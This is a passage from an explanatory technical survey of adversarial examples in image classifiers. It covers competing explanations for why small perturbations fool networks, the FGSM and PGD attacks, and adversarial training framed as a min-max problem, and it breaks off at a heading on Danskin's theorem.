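A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds constants and replaces negative results with zero. The last two steps never increase the distance between two inputs, so Lₖ is at most the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector (the largest singular value of W). The values of Lₖ for successive layers multiply, because each layer may stretch what the previous layer has stretched.

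For AlexNet's eight main layers the bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, and their product is about 790,000. The authors stressed that such a loose bound allows adversarial examples but doesn't imply that any exist, whereas a small enough bound would rule them out. They suggested penalizing the bounds during training. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, prepared for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, called the analysis unpersuasive as an explanation, because a Lipschitz constant describes the whole input space and the failures occur next to particular images. The bounds also don't explain transfer. Later work better explained why small changes have such large effects.

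### The first training on adversarial examples

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also tested whether training on adversarial examples could improve a network. The MNIST training data was mixed with a pool of adversarial examples, a random part of which was continually replaced with new ones. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2%. Networks of that size had an error of about 1.6% with a penalty on the weights, or 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

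These figures are for unmodified test images. The paper gives no robust accuracy for the retrained network, and according to the Carnegie Mellon notes, training may have only moved the adversarial examples elsewhere. The improvement also depended on perturbing the outputs of each layer, with a separate pool of examples for each, and perturbing the higher layers seemed more useful than perturbing the image. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote a year later that the method had been impractical because every new example required a separate optimization that took a lot of computation.

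Szegedy and colleagues compared the method to hard-negative mining, a computer vision technique in which a researcher finds the training examples that a model gets badly wrong, gives them more weight and trains again. Their new step was to compute hard examples instead of searching for them in the data. They did not derive the method from robust optimization. The paper has no min-max objective or uncertainty set, and none of its 13 references is to that field or to the work on evading spam filters. Others later made the connection to robust optimization by writing training on adversarial examples as a min-max problem.

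### What counts as an adversarial perturbation

Several other kinds of input also make classifiers err, and papers sometimes discuss them under the same name.

| Input | Starting point | Choice of the change | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | A labelled image | Aimed at a given model, within a size limit | That of the original |
| Noisy image | A labelled image | Random | That of the original |
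| Corrupted image | A labelled image | A fixed recipe, such as blur | That of the original |
| Fooling image | Anything, even static | Aimed at a given model, with no size limit | None |
| Input from a new distribution | None | No deliberate change | Its own |

The worst perturbation of length R changes a linear classifier's score by R‖w‖₂. A random perturbation of the same length typically changes the score by only about R‖w‖₂/√d, where d is the number of inputs, because only a small part of it points along w. Random noise must therefore be about √d times as long to have the same effect, which is 28 times for an MNIST digit and 388 times for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derived this scaling for linear classifiers with random weights and found that the resulting bounds accurately predicted the behaviour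 of deep image classifiers. The MNIST results above roughly fit this scaling, since noise 16 times the size of the adversarial changes caused errors on about half the digits.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models on their robustness to worst-case changes and their probability of answering correctly under random ones. Good performance on one measure doesn't guarantee good performance on the other. Training on worst-case changes generally improved both. Methods designed for random changes kept more standard accuracy but were less robust to worst-case changes.

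Robustness to common corruptions such as blur is an average too. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 of them to ImageNet at five levels of severity and gave the definition

average over corruptions c of P[f(c(x)) = y]

where P is the probability over images x with labels y. They contrasted it with the minimum of P[f(x + δ) = y] over all small δ. Read literally, that formula picks one δ for every image, so it is less strict than robust accuracy:

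P[f(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ]

They found that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, still made a classifier considerably steadier under everyday changes such as small shifts and rotations, so a model can gain one property without the other. If an adversary searched for the most harmful blur, that would again be a worst-case problem, with a set of blurs as the perturbation set.

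Fooling images have no correct label. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made them by randomly mutating images and keeping whichever version gave a network the most confidence in some class. Within 50 generations, an MNIST network was at least 99.99% confident that patterns resembling no digit were digits. ImageNet networks were harder to fool. When each pixel could mutate separately, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, but a method that favoured regular patterns reached 88.11% after 5,000. Goodfellow, in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, calls these images "rubbish class examples" to distinguish them from adversarial examples. Robust accuracy doesn't measure a network's confidence in them, since it only considers changes to labelled images.

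Whether an input counts as adversarial or merely as coming from a new distribution depends partly on the definition. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, even if it is not close to an ordinary image. His example is a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model could label only as "material". He counts it as adversarial because he looked for a strange setting that would fool the model. If somebody had taken the same photograph while shopping, it would have been merely unusual. The narrower definition requires a small change to an image with a known label, so it excludes the photograph in both cases. Goodfellow regards small-change problems as a toy game for basic research, useful because the original image's label is also correct for all the images close to it.

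### When people see the change too

That convenience depends on the change preserving the correct label, but the definition doesn't require the change to be invisible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that if adversarial examples had to be imperceptible or differ from human judgment, they would be impossible to make for humans. They computed changes of up to 32 brightness steps to fool ten networks and showed the changed pictures to 38 people for about 65 milliseconds each. People made more mistakes on these than on pictures with the same changes flipped upside down. With unlimited time they generally named the original class, so the changed pictures counted as adversarial examples for people too.

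Smaller changes can slightly influence people even without a time limit. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two altered copies of one picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. With changes of 2 to 16 steps, people picked the copy that the networks favoured a few percentage points more often than chance. This is consistent with the definition, because people were comparing two versions of the same picture, and its class was never in doubt.

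In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs within an ℓ2 limit of 30, a range in which people ignore random changes. Changes computed against an ordinary network barely affected what people reported. When the changes came from a network trained to resist perturbations, about 90% of reports no longer named the original category. The researchers could also steer people toward a category picked in advance, which people chose about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

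Suppose such a change makes a picture of a dog look like a frog to people, and a classifier labels it "frog". Robust accuracy with a limit of 30 would count this as an error, because the label is still "dog". That is correct if people have only been tricked, but if the picture now shows a frog, the classifier is right and the change is not an adversarial perturbation. Elsayed and colleagues would decide between the two by giving people more time to look. Gaziv and colleagues found that the effect hardly varied between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, which favours a real change of class, though 800 milliseconds is far short of unlimited viewing. The class also can't be checked against a real animal, because the altered image is no longer a photograph of anything.

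A robust classifier can't replace human judges here. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images on which two robust classifiers disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Another 17 robust models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

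A limit of 30 therefore puts in doubt the usual assumption that no allowed change alters the correct label. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, this limit allows an average change of about 20 brightness steps, some 12 times the distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed in the original experiments to make AlexNet label images "ostrich". But the assumption can also fail at much smaller limits. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using changes so small that some classifiers provably give the same answer with or without them.

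## Why small changes can move a network's answer

Researchers have proposed several explanations for adversarial examples since 2013. All of them predict that such examples exist, so a better test is whether they account for two observations from the first experiments: examples made to fool one network often fool others, and random noise of the same size has little effect.

### Rare pockets

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* offered the earliest explanation, an informal one. A deep network is a highly non-linear function, so its answer could change abruptly between neighbouring points. The paper suggested that wrong answers occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability, which random sampling almost never hits but which are spread so finely that one lies next to virtually every image. It compared these pockets to the rational numbers. A real number drawn at random is practically certain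 to be irrational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) turned the comparison into a classifier meant to separate positive from negative numbers. It is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. It therefore makes no errors on random test numbers, even though each of them has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin then asked why training would produce such a strange rule, which the 2013 paper had not explained.

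The pocket picture explains why random noise seldom changes a network's answer, but not why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because two networks would need their pockets in the same places. The LessWrong essay *ironing out the squiggles* makes the same point about software, that different hastily written programs are unlikely to share the same bug.

Goodfellow and colleagues also found direct evidence against the idea that these wrong answers occur only in tiny pockets. They moved an MNIST digit steadily along one harmful direction and plotted the network's ten scores. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range, whereas an image in a tiny pocket would soon have left it. They also averaged the outputs of twelve networks with different random starting points, which should cancel errors peculiar to one network. Changes computed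 against a single member still fooled the ensemble 87.9% of the time, compared with 91.1% for changes computed against all twelve.

### Many small contributions

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. In their account, a network's scores respond to small changes roughly as a weighted sum would. Because an image has thousands of pixel values and the size limit applies to each one separately, thousands of changes, each too small to notice, can add up to a large change in a score.

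Take a score w·x with n inputs and weights of average size m. By the margin formula for linear classifiers, the worst-case shift within an ℓ∞ limit is ε‖w‖₁, which equals εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image n is 3,072. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314, each input contributes about 0.000314 and the total is

3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.96

If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by ε, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only

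√3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.017

The adversary shifts the score √3,072, or about 55, times as far as typical random noise of the same size. To match that shift, the noise would have to change each pixel value by about 1.7, more than the whole range from black to white. (If the weights differ in size, the ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is about 44 for normally distributed weights.) The linear account therefore explains why random noise has so little effect.

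The linear explanation also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between models. If the direction of a change matters more than its exact end point, a change made for one model will harm any other whose gradient points roughly the same way, and models that learn the same task tend to learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST by making adversarial examples for a deep maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, and giving them to a linear softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds to an image's distance from stored points and is much less linear, agreed 54.3% of the time. With nine wrong digits available, even that is well above chance, so similar linear behaviour is probably only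 part of the reason.

### The fast gradient sign method

If a network is nearly linear close to an image, an attacker can skip the long search of 2013. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small change δ,

loss(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ loss(θ, x, y) + g·δ

The right-hand side is linear in δ, so the worst change within an ℓ∞ limit follows as it did for a linear classifier, with g in place of the weights:

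δ = ε · sign(g)

with a predicted rise in loss of ε‖g‖₁. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs only one gradient computation per image. For a linear classifier with two classes it finds exactly the worst change, but for a deep network it is an approximation.

| Model | Test images | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
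| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The success of such a crude attack was the main evidence for the linear account. The RBF network also made many mistakes, but it assigned them very low confidence. Training on images with random changes of ±0.25 to each pixel value gave hardly any protection, since a maxout network trained that way still misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM examples.

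These perturbations were larger than those in most later work. An ε of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 brightness steps, a clearly visible change. Goodfellow and colleagues considered it fair because almost all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 limit of 0.1 applies to rescaled pixel values, so it isn't directly comparable with 8/255.

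### Objections to the linear account

The arithmetic shows that a worst-case change shifts the score far more than a random one, but whether a shift of 0.96 is enough to change the answer depends on how large the original score was. Tanay and Griffin pointed out that the score w·x also grows in proportion to the number of inputs if the weights and pixel values stay similar, so the ratio of the shift to the score stays the same.

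They checked this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of input dimensions by 51. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed changes with an ℓ2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both amount to an average change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the added dimensions had not made the classifier easier to fool.

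Their second counterexample is a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 pixel image is random noise, and the right half is solid black or solid white. A linear support vector machine learns weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would then be unsure of the class too. This classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension are not enough to produce adversarial examples. Something else must make the margins of real image classifiers small compared with ε‖w‖₁.

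Tanay and Griffin also doubted that linear classifiers on MNIST have the same problem as deep networks. The changes that make a linear classifier confuse 3s and 7s are easy to see and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool a deep ImageNet classifier look like static.

A deep network is not linear across the whole perturbation set. Common networks are built from linear pieces, but a change of 8/255 can cross from one piece to another, which changes the gradient. If the loss were linear throughout the set, FGSM would find its maximum in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small gradient steps and returns to the perturbation set after each one. Gorton and Lewis (2025) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that PGD typically succeeds more often than FGSM. Because networks are only approximately linear, one step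 can do a lot of damage without finding the worst change.

Tanay and Griffin proposed instead that the decision boundary is tilted. Images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and a boundary can separate the classes correctly within that part and still lie very close to it. Suppose the first of two inputs is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always 0. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 10) both classify every example correctly, so the training data doesn't rule out either pair. The boundary is 1 away from each example with the first pair, but only 1/√101, or about 0.1, away with the second. In their experiments with support vector machines, a weaker penalty on the weights allowed more tilt and stronger adversarial examples.

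Few random changes point straight at a tilted boundary, so this account fits the finding that random noise rarely changes a network's answer. It is harder to explain transfer, where a change made to fool one network can also fool another. If a boundary tilts because the network has overfitted its particular training images, another network's boundary should tilt in a different direction. The two boundaries will tilt the same way only if something in the data makes that tilt useful.

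### Predictive but fragile features

A small change to the example shows how the data could do this. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed. The first averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A classifier that uses only the first input is right 84% of the time, one that uses only the second is right 98% of the time, and the best combination reaches 99%. The best weights are 1 and 40, so a typical example of the first class has a score of 5. Lowering the second input by 0.2 reduces the score to −3. In this example the tilt makes the classifier more accurate, and every well-trained classifier will have it.

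Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary image collections are like this. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over images. It is robustly useful if it remains correlated with the label under the worst allowed change:

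E[min over δ in Δ: y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but small changes to the input can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. If the data contain non-robust features, networks will learn them, and an attacker can reverse them.

To test this, they built a training set in which only the fragile features pointed to the right answer:

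1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule such as "the next class in the list".
3. They used PGD to find a small change that made the network answer with the target class.
4. They stored the altered image with the target class as its label, so that to a person the set looked mislabelled.
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled test images.

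They repeated this on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result for fixed targets is lower but more informative. Under the fixed rule, every training picture of a cat is labeled "deer", so a network that relied on the visible cat would answer "deer" for normal cats and score close to zero. The network must therefore have learned its correct answers from something in the small changes.

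The account explains transfer directly, because networks that learn from similar data learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed-target set. The kinds that learned the most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. The account explains less about random noise. A feature can be fragile under worst-case changes but steady under random ones if it adds up weak evidence from many pixels, as in the linear account.

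They also tried removing the fragile features from the training images. Starting from an unrelated picture, they adjusted the pixels until a robust network's last internal layer responded almost as it did to a given training image, then gave the result that image's label. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a partly robust network. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and measured robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255, compared with 3.7% after ordinary training on the original images. At the usual limit of 8/255, it was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the robust network. The training data clearly affect robustness, but filtering them this way gives little protection at that limit.

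### Features and bugs

The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, independently reproduced the relabelling result.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether PGD might also add faint traces of ordinary, robust features to the altered images. He trained a linear classifier on provably robust features alone. With random targets, it reached 23.5% on the normal test images, so such traces explain some of the accuracy. With fixed targets, it reached 6.81%, which is below chance, and Goh concluded that fragile features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the fixed-target experiment.

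Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when nobody alters the images. He trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these alone reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. In his view, the labels carry information about the first network, and the perturbations are unnecessary. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answered that this information is exactly the set of useful features the first network had learned.

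An experiment in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) supports that answer but limits the original claim. Nakkiran searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others still gave the right answer. At 8/255 his attack succeeded 98.6% of the time, but the changes fooled a newly trained network in the intended way only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment with these images, the new network scored 2.5% on normal test images, compared with 23.7% using ordinary PGD. If labels from the first network were enough to pass on what it had learned, both sets should have worked equally well. The experiment also shows that a network has many adversarial examples that involve no shared feature, which Nakkiran calls bugs.

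Adversarial examples can arise even when the data have no fragile features. Nakkiran made images that were all black or all white, coded as −1 and 1, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9. He then trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted even the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 was enough to change this network's answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

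Engstrom and colleagues accepted that bugs exist and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from features. To measure how common each kind is, Crawford and colleagues gave each successful PGD example to four more networks of the same design. They compared how far the example moved those networks' average output with the usual difference in output between normal images of the two classes. They count an example as a bug if it moved the average by less than a tenth of that difference. The last column below shows the share of examples that were bugs.

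| ε | Accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network under attack | Share of successful attacks that were bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Very small changes therefore mostly exploit quirks of one network, and larger ones mostly exploit what several networks have learned. However, the last row covers only the changes that PGD finds, not all those within the size limit. Nakkiran's attack found bugs for nearly every image at 8/255 because it was designed to find them.

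The bugs resemble the pockets described in 2013. The loss around them has a sharp, narrow minimum, and small random rotations, crops and colour shifts restored the original answer in about 86% of cases, compared with fewer than 5% for ordinary PGD examples. Fixing bugs helps mainly against the smallest perturbations. When Crawford and colleagues trained a network with sharpness-aware minimization, which keeps the loss low when the parameters change slightly, the share of bugs at 1/255 fell to 27.8% and accuracy rose to 79.1%. At 8/255, the usual limit, accuracy was still only 0.6%, and the change needed to reach the shared features was no larger than before.

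It is less certain whether the shared features belong to the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared four ways of training and found that fragile features taken from networks trained on labels were largely useless to networks trained without labels. It concluded that these features are shortcuts for one style of training. This fits the transfer results, which mostly concern networks trained on labels, but it weakens the claim that any good learner would pick up the same features.

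### High-dimensional geometry

In another group of arguments, the vulnerability comes from the space that images lie in, regardless of what the network has learned. These arguments rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of almost all points in a high-dimensional shape to lie close to any region of reasonable size.

On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a random point's position along any fixed direction is close to normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. Suppose a classifier is wrong only on a cap at one end that holds 1% of the points. The edge of the cap is 2.33 standard deviations, or about 0.042, from the sphere's middle plane. Half of all points lie on the cap's side of that plane, so they are within about 0.042 of an error. By a classical theorem, of all regions of a given size, a cap has the smallest share of the sphere within any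 given distance of it. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of the sphere therefore has an error within about 0.042 of at least half the points, wherever its errors are.

In 2018, Justin Gilmer and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to a problem in which each class occupies one of two concentric spheres. They assumed that the data are spread evenly over a sphere and that the classifier already makes some errors. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that results which define adversarial examples by their closeness to such errors do not apply to a classifier that makes none.

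Ali Shafahi and colleagues removed the second assumption. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality*, their theorem shows that adversarial examples are inevitable in high dimensions, even for perfect classifiers, if the inputs lie in the unit cube (every pixel value is between 0 and 1) and the density of each class is bounded. The bound prevents any small region from holding far more of a class than its volume would suggest. A related result also holds for any classifier when a smooth function generates the images from Gaussian random numbers.

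Real images fit the bounded-density assumption poorly. Random pixel values look like static and almost never like a horse, so images of horses fill a tiny part of the cube. If a class used only half the range of each of 3,072 pixel values, it would fill at most 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the cube, and its peak density would be at least 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits. The theorem guarantees little when the bound is that large. Later work, which the same paper cites, shows that adversarial examples are not inevitable when each class is sufficiently localized.

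Concentration of measure explains well why random noise does little. On the sphere above, a random step of length 0.042 moves a point only about 0.0008 toward the cap. Concentration doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers, because the theorems guarantee that each classifier has an error near most points, but not that two classifiers have errors in the same places.

### Superposition

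A more recent explanation concerns how networks store information. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations. Many researchers think that a network represents a concept such as "fur" or "wheel" as a direction in the space of these lists. They call the concept a feature, using the word more narrowly than Ilyas and colleagues do. A layer with 500 numbers can have only 500 directions at right angles to one another. But since most concepts are absent from most images, the network can store many more than 500 concepts by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small artificial networks in 2022 and suggested that it might cause adversarial examples.

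When the directions for two features overlap, changing one feature also changes the apparent amount of the other. Suppose 200 features each have an overlap (a dot product) of 0.05 with the direction for "frog". An attacker who raises or lowers each of them by 0.1, whichever favours "frog", adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 to the apparent amount of frog. If the signs of these changes were random, the typical effect would be about 0.07. Normal images activate few features at once, so this interference stays small unless someone deliberately creates it. This is the same sum as in the linear account, but over features inside the network. It is also consistent with the weakness of random noise, because random changes mostly cancel.

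Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed more of them into the same 20 numbers, and vulnerability to an ℓ2 attack generally rose. Making the networks more robust by training them on adversarial examples reduced superposition and roughly halved the interference between features.

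In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used a toy task in which a network must identify the class with the most evidence. The correct answer can always be computed, so they could discard input changes that altered the correct class. When the network had enough room to represent every class separately, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With less room, the attacks succeeded, and the changes that PGD found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match).

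They give the most specific account here of how attacks transfer between networks. Classes that often occur together constrain how a network can arrange its directions. When the training data had no such correlations, networks with different random starting points arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlations between pairs of classes raised the transfer rate to 33%, and a pattern of correlations across all the classes raised it to 98%.

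The evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Nobody can directly change the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis could only compare ImageNet networks that differed in robustness. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a combination of a few features, and found that these reconstructed the robust networks' activations more accurately. Less superposition would produce this result, but the measure is indirect. In the last stage of an ordinary network, an average of 126 of the autoencoder's features were active on normal images, 128 on FGSM examples and 351 on PGD examples. PGD thus activates many unrelated features, as the theory predicts, but FGSM also fools networks and barely changes the number of active features at this stage.

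Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the final layers of vision transformers, a common type of image classifier. When a CIFAR-10 network had to represent its ten classes with only two numbers, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes it wasn't aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation was 0.16. Strong regularization had a similar effect to narrowing. In a network with 384 numbers in that layer, it reduced the directions the network actually used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

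They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but have not shown that it is necessary. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has far more than ten numbers in its last hidden layer, so overlap between the ten class directions probably explains little of its vulnerability. Superposition may matter more in earlier layers, where a network must represent many more features than there are classes, but measuring it there requires finding the features first.

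## Adversarial training as a min-max problem

A deep network does not have to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, whatever their cause. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a linear classifier cannot stay constant around each training image and still give different answers to different images. A deep network with enough hidden units can represent such a function, but ordinary training does not optimize for it. Adversarial training instead trains the network on perturbed images, recomputing the perturbations against the network as it learns.

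### Training on FGSM examples

FGSM, with its single gradient computation per image, made this affordable in 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues minimized an equal mixture of two losses,

½ · loss(θ, x, y) + ½ · loss(θ, x + ε·sign(g), y)

where g is the gradient with respect to the input for the current parameters. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this reduced a maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also helped on unmodified digits. A network with 1,600 units per layer had a test error of 1.14% with ordinary training and about 0.78% with the mixture. When the new network did misclassify an FGSM example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

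For logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smooth loss, FGSM finds the exact worst case, so the perturbed part of the objective has a closed form, the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

For a linear classifier, the min-max problem puts the worst-case margin inside the loss, as in older work that gave every training example its own set of possible disturbances. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that adversarial training can be seen as minimizing the worst-case error against an adversary. For deep networks, however, they tested it only with FGSM, the attack they had used in training.

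### Two derivations from robust optimization

Two groups took the worst-case reading as their starting point in 2015. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, surrounded each training image xᵢ with its own uncertainty set Uᵢ and proposed to

minimize over θ: Σᵢ max over x̃ᵢ in Uᵢ: loss(θ, x̃ᵢ, yᵢ)

Finding the exact maximum is intractable in general, so they alternated between changing the images to raise the loss and changing the parameters to lower it. The first step treats the loss as linear around each image. For an ℓ∞ set, this gives FGSM. For an ℓ2 set, it gives a step along the gradient, and for an ℓ1 set, it changes only the single pixel value to which the loss is most sensitive. FGSM training is therefore one case of a general method. Each round needs two passes through the network instead of one, so training takes about twice as long.

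To test the method, Shaham and colleagues collected 1,712 altered CIFAR-10 images that fooled an ordinary network. A network trained with the ℓ∞ set classified 65% of them correctly, and its standard accuracy was 91.36%, slightly above the ordinary network's 90.79%. Because the images were made to fool the ordinary network, the 65% measures resistance to transferred examples. They also attacked each network through its own gradient, but only with FGSM.

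Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, used almost the same objective. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, their training raised accuracy under their strongest attack from 46.6% to 75.0%. But a network with batch normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer, reached 73.8% under the same attack without adversarial training, so the attack was probably weak.

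### The objective and its two halves

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, kept the objective and solved the attacker's half more thoroughly. They wrote it as

minimize over θ: E[ max over δ in S: L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L is the loss, S is the perturbation set (Δ in the notation used so far) and E is the average over the distribution that the images come from. They traced formulations of this kind back to Wald.

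The inner problem, the maximum over δ, is to attack a fixed network. The outer problem, the minimum over θ, is to train a network that withstands the attack. FGSM and its successors approximate the inner maximum, and earlier methods of training on adversarial examples approximate the full min-max problem. The objective also sets a target that doesn't depend on any particular attack. If the inner maximum is close to zero for an image, no perturbation in S can make the network misclassify it.

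Neither the outer nor the inner problem has the convexity that made robust linear programs solvable. The loss is not convex in the parameters, so the outer problem may have many local minima. The loss is also not concave in δ, so the inner problem may have many local maxima.

### Projected gradient descent in the training loop

Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with PGD. For an ℓ∞ limit, one step is

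δ ← project(δ + α · sign(gradient of L at x + δ))

where α is the step size. The gradient comes from the perturbed image x + δ, not from the original, so each step can correct the direction of the one before. The projection moves δ to the nearest point of the perturbation set. For an ℓ∞ limit, this means cutting any entry above ε back to ε and any entry below −ε back to −ε. Many implementations also keep the pixel values within their legal range. (The loss goes up, so the method is really gradient ascent, but the name has stuck.)

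On CIFAR-10 they used ε = 8 and α = 2, measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The table shows how one step changes three made-up pixel values.

| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pixel value | 120 | 60 | 253 |
| Change so far | +7 | −3 | +1 |
| Slope of the loss | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0.03 |
| Change after a step of 2 | +9 | −5 | +3 |
| Change after projection | +8 | −5 | +2 |
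| New pixel value | 128 | 55 | 255 |

The first value reaches the size limit, and the third reaches the top of the brightness scale. The slopes differ by a factor of 40, but all three values move by 2 because PGD uses only the sign of each slope here. Under an ℓ2 limit, PGD instead steps along the gradient itself and shortens δ whenever its length exceeds ε.

The complete training loop for CIFAR-10 is:

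1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. For each image, pick a random δ within the size limit.
3. Apply seven PGD steps to δ, with the parameters held fixed.
4. Hold δ fixed and compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the parameters.
5. Average these gradients over the batch and shift the parameters a little in the opposite direction.
6. Discard the perturbations and go on to the next batch.

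When the same image comes up again, PGD starts afresh from another random point and attacks the network as it is by then.

### Danskin's theorem

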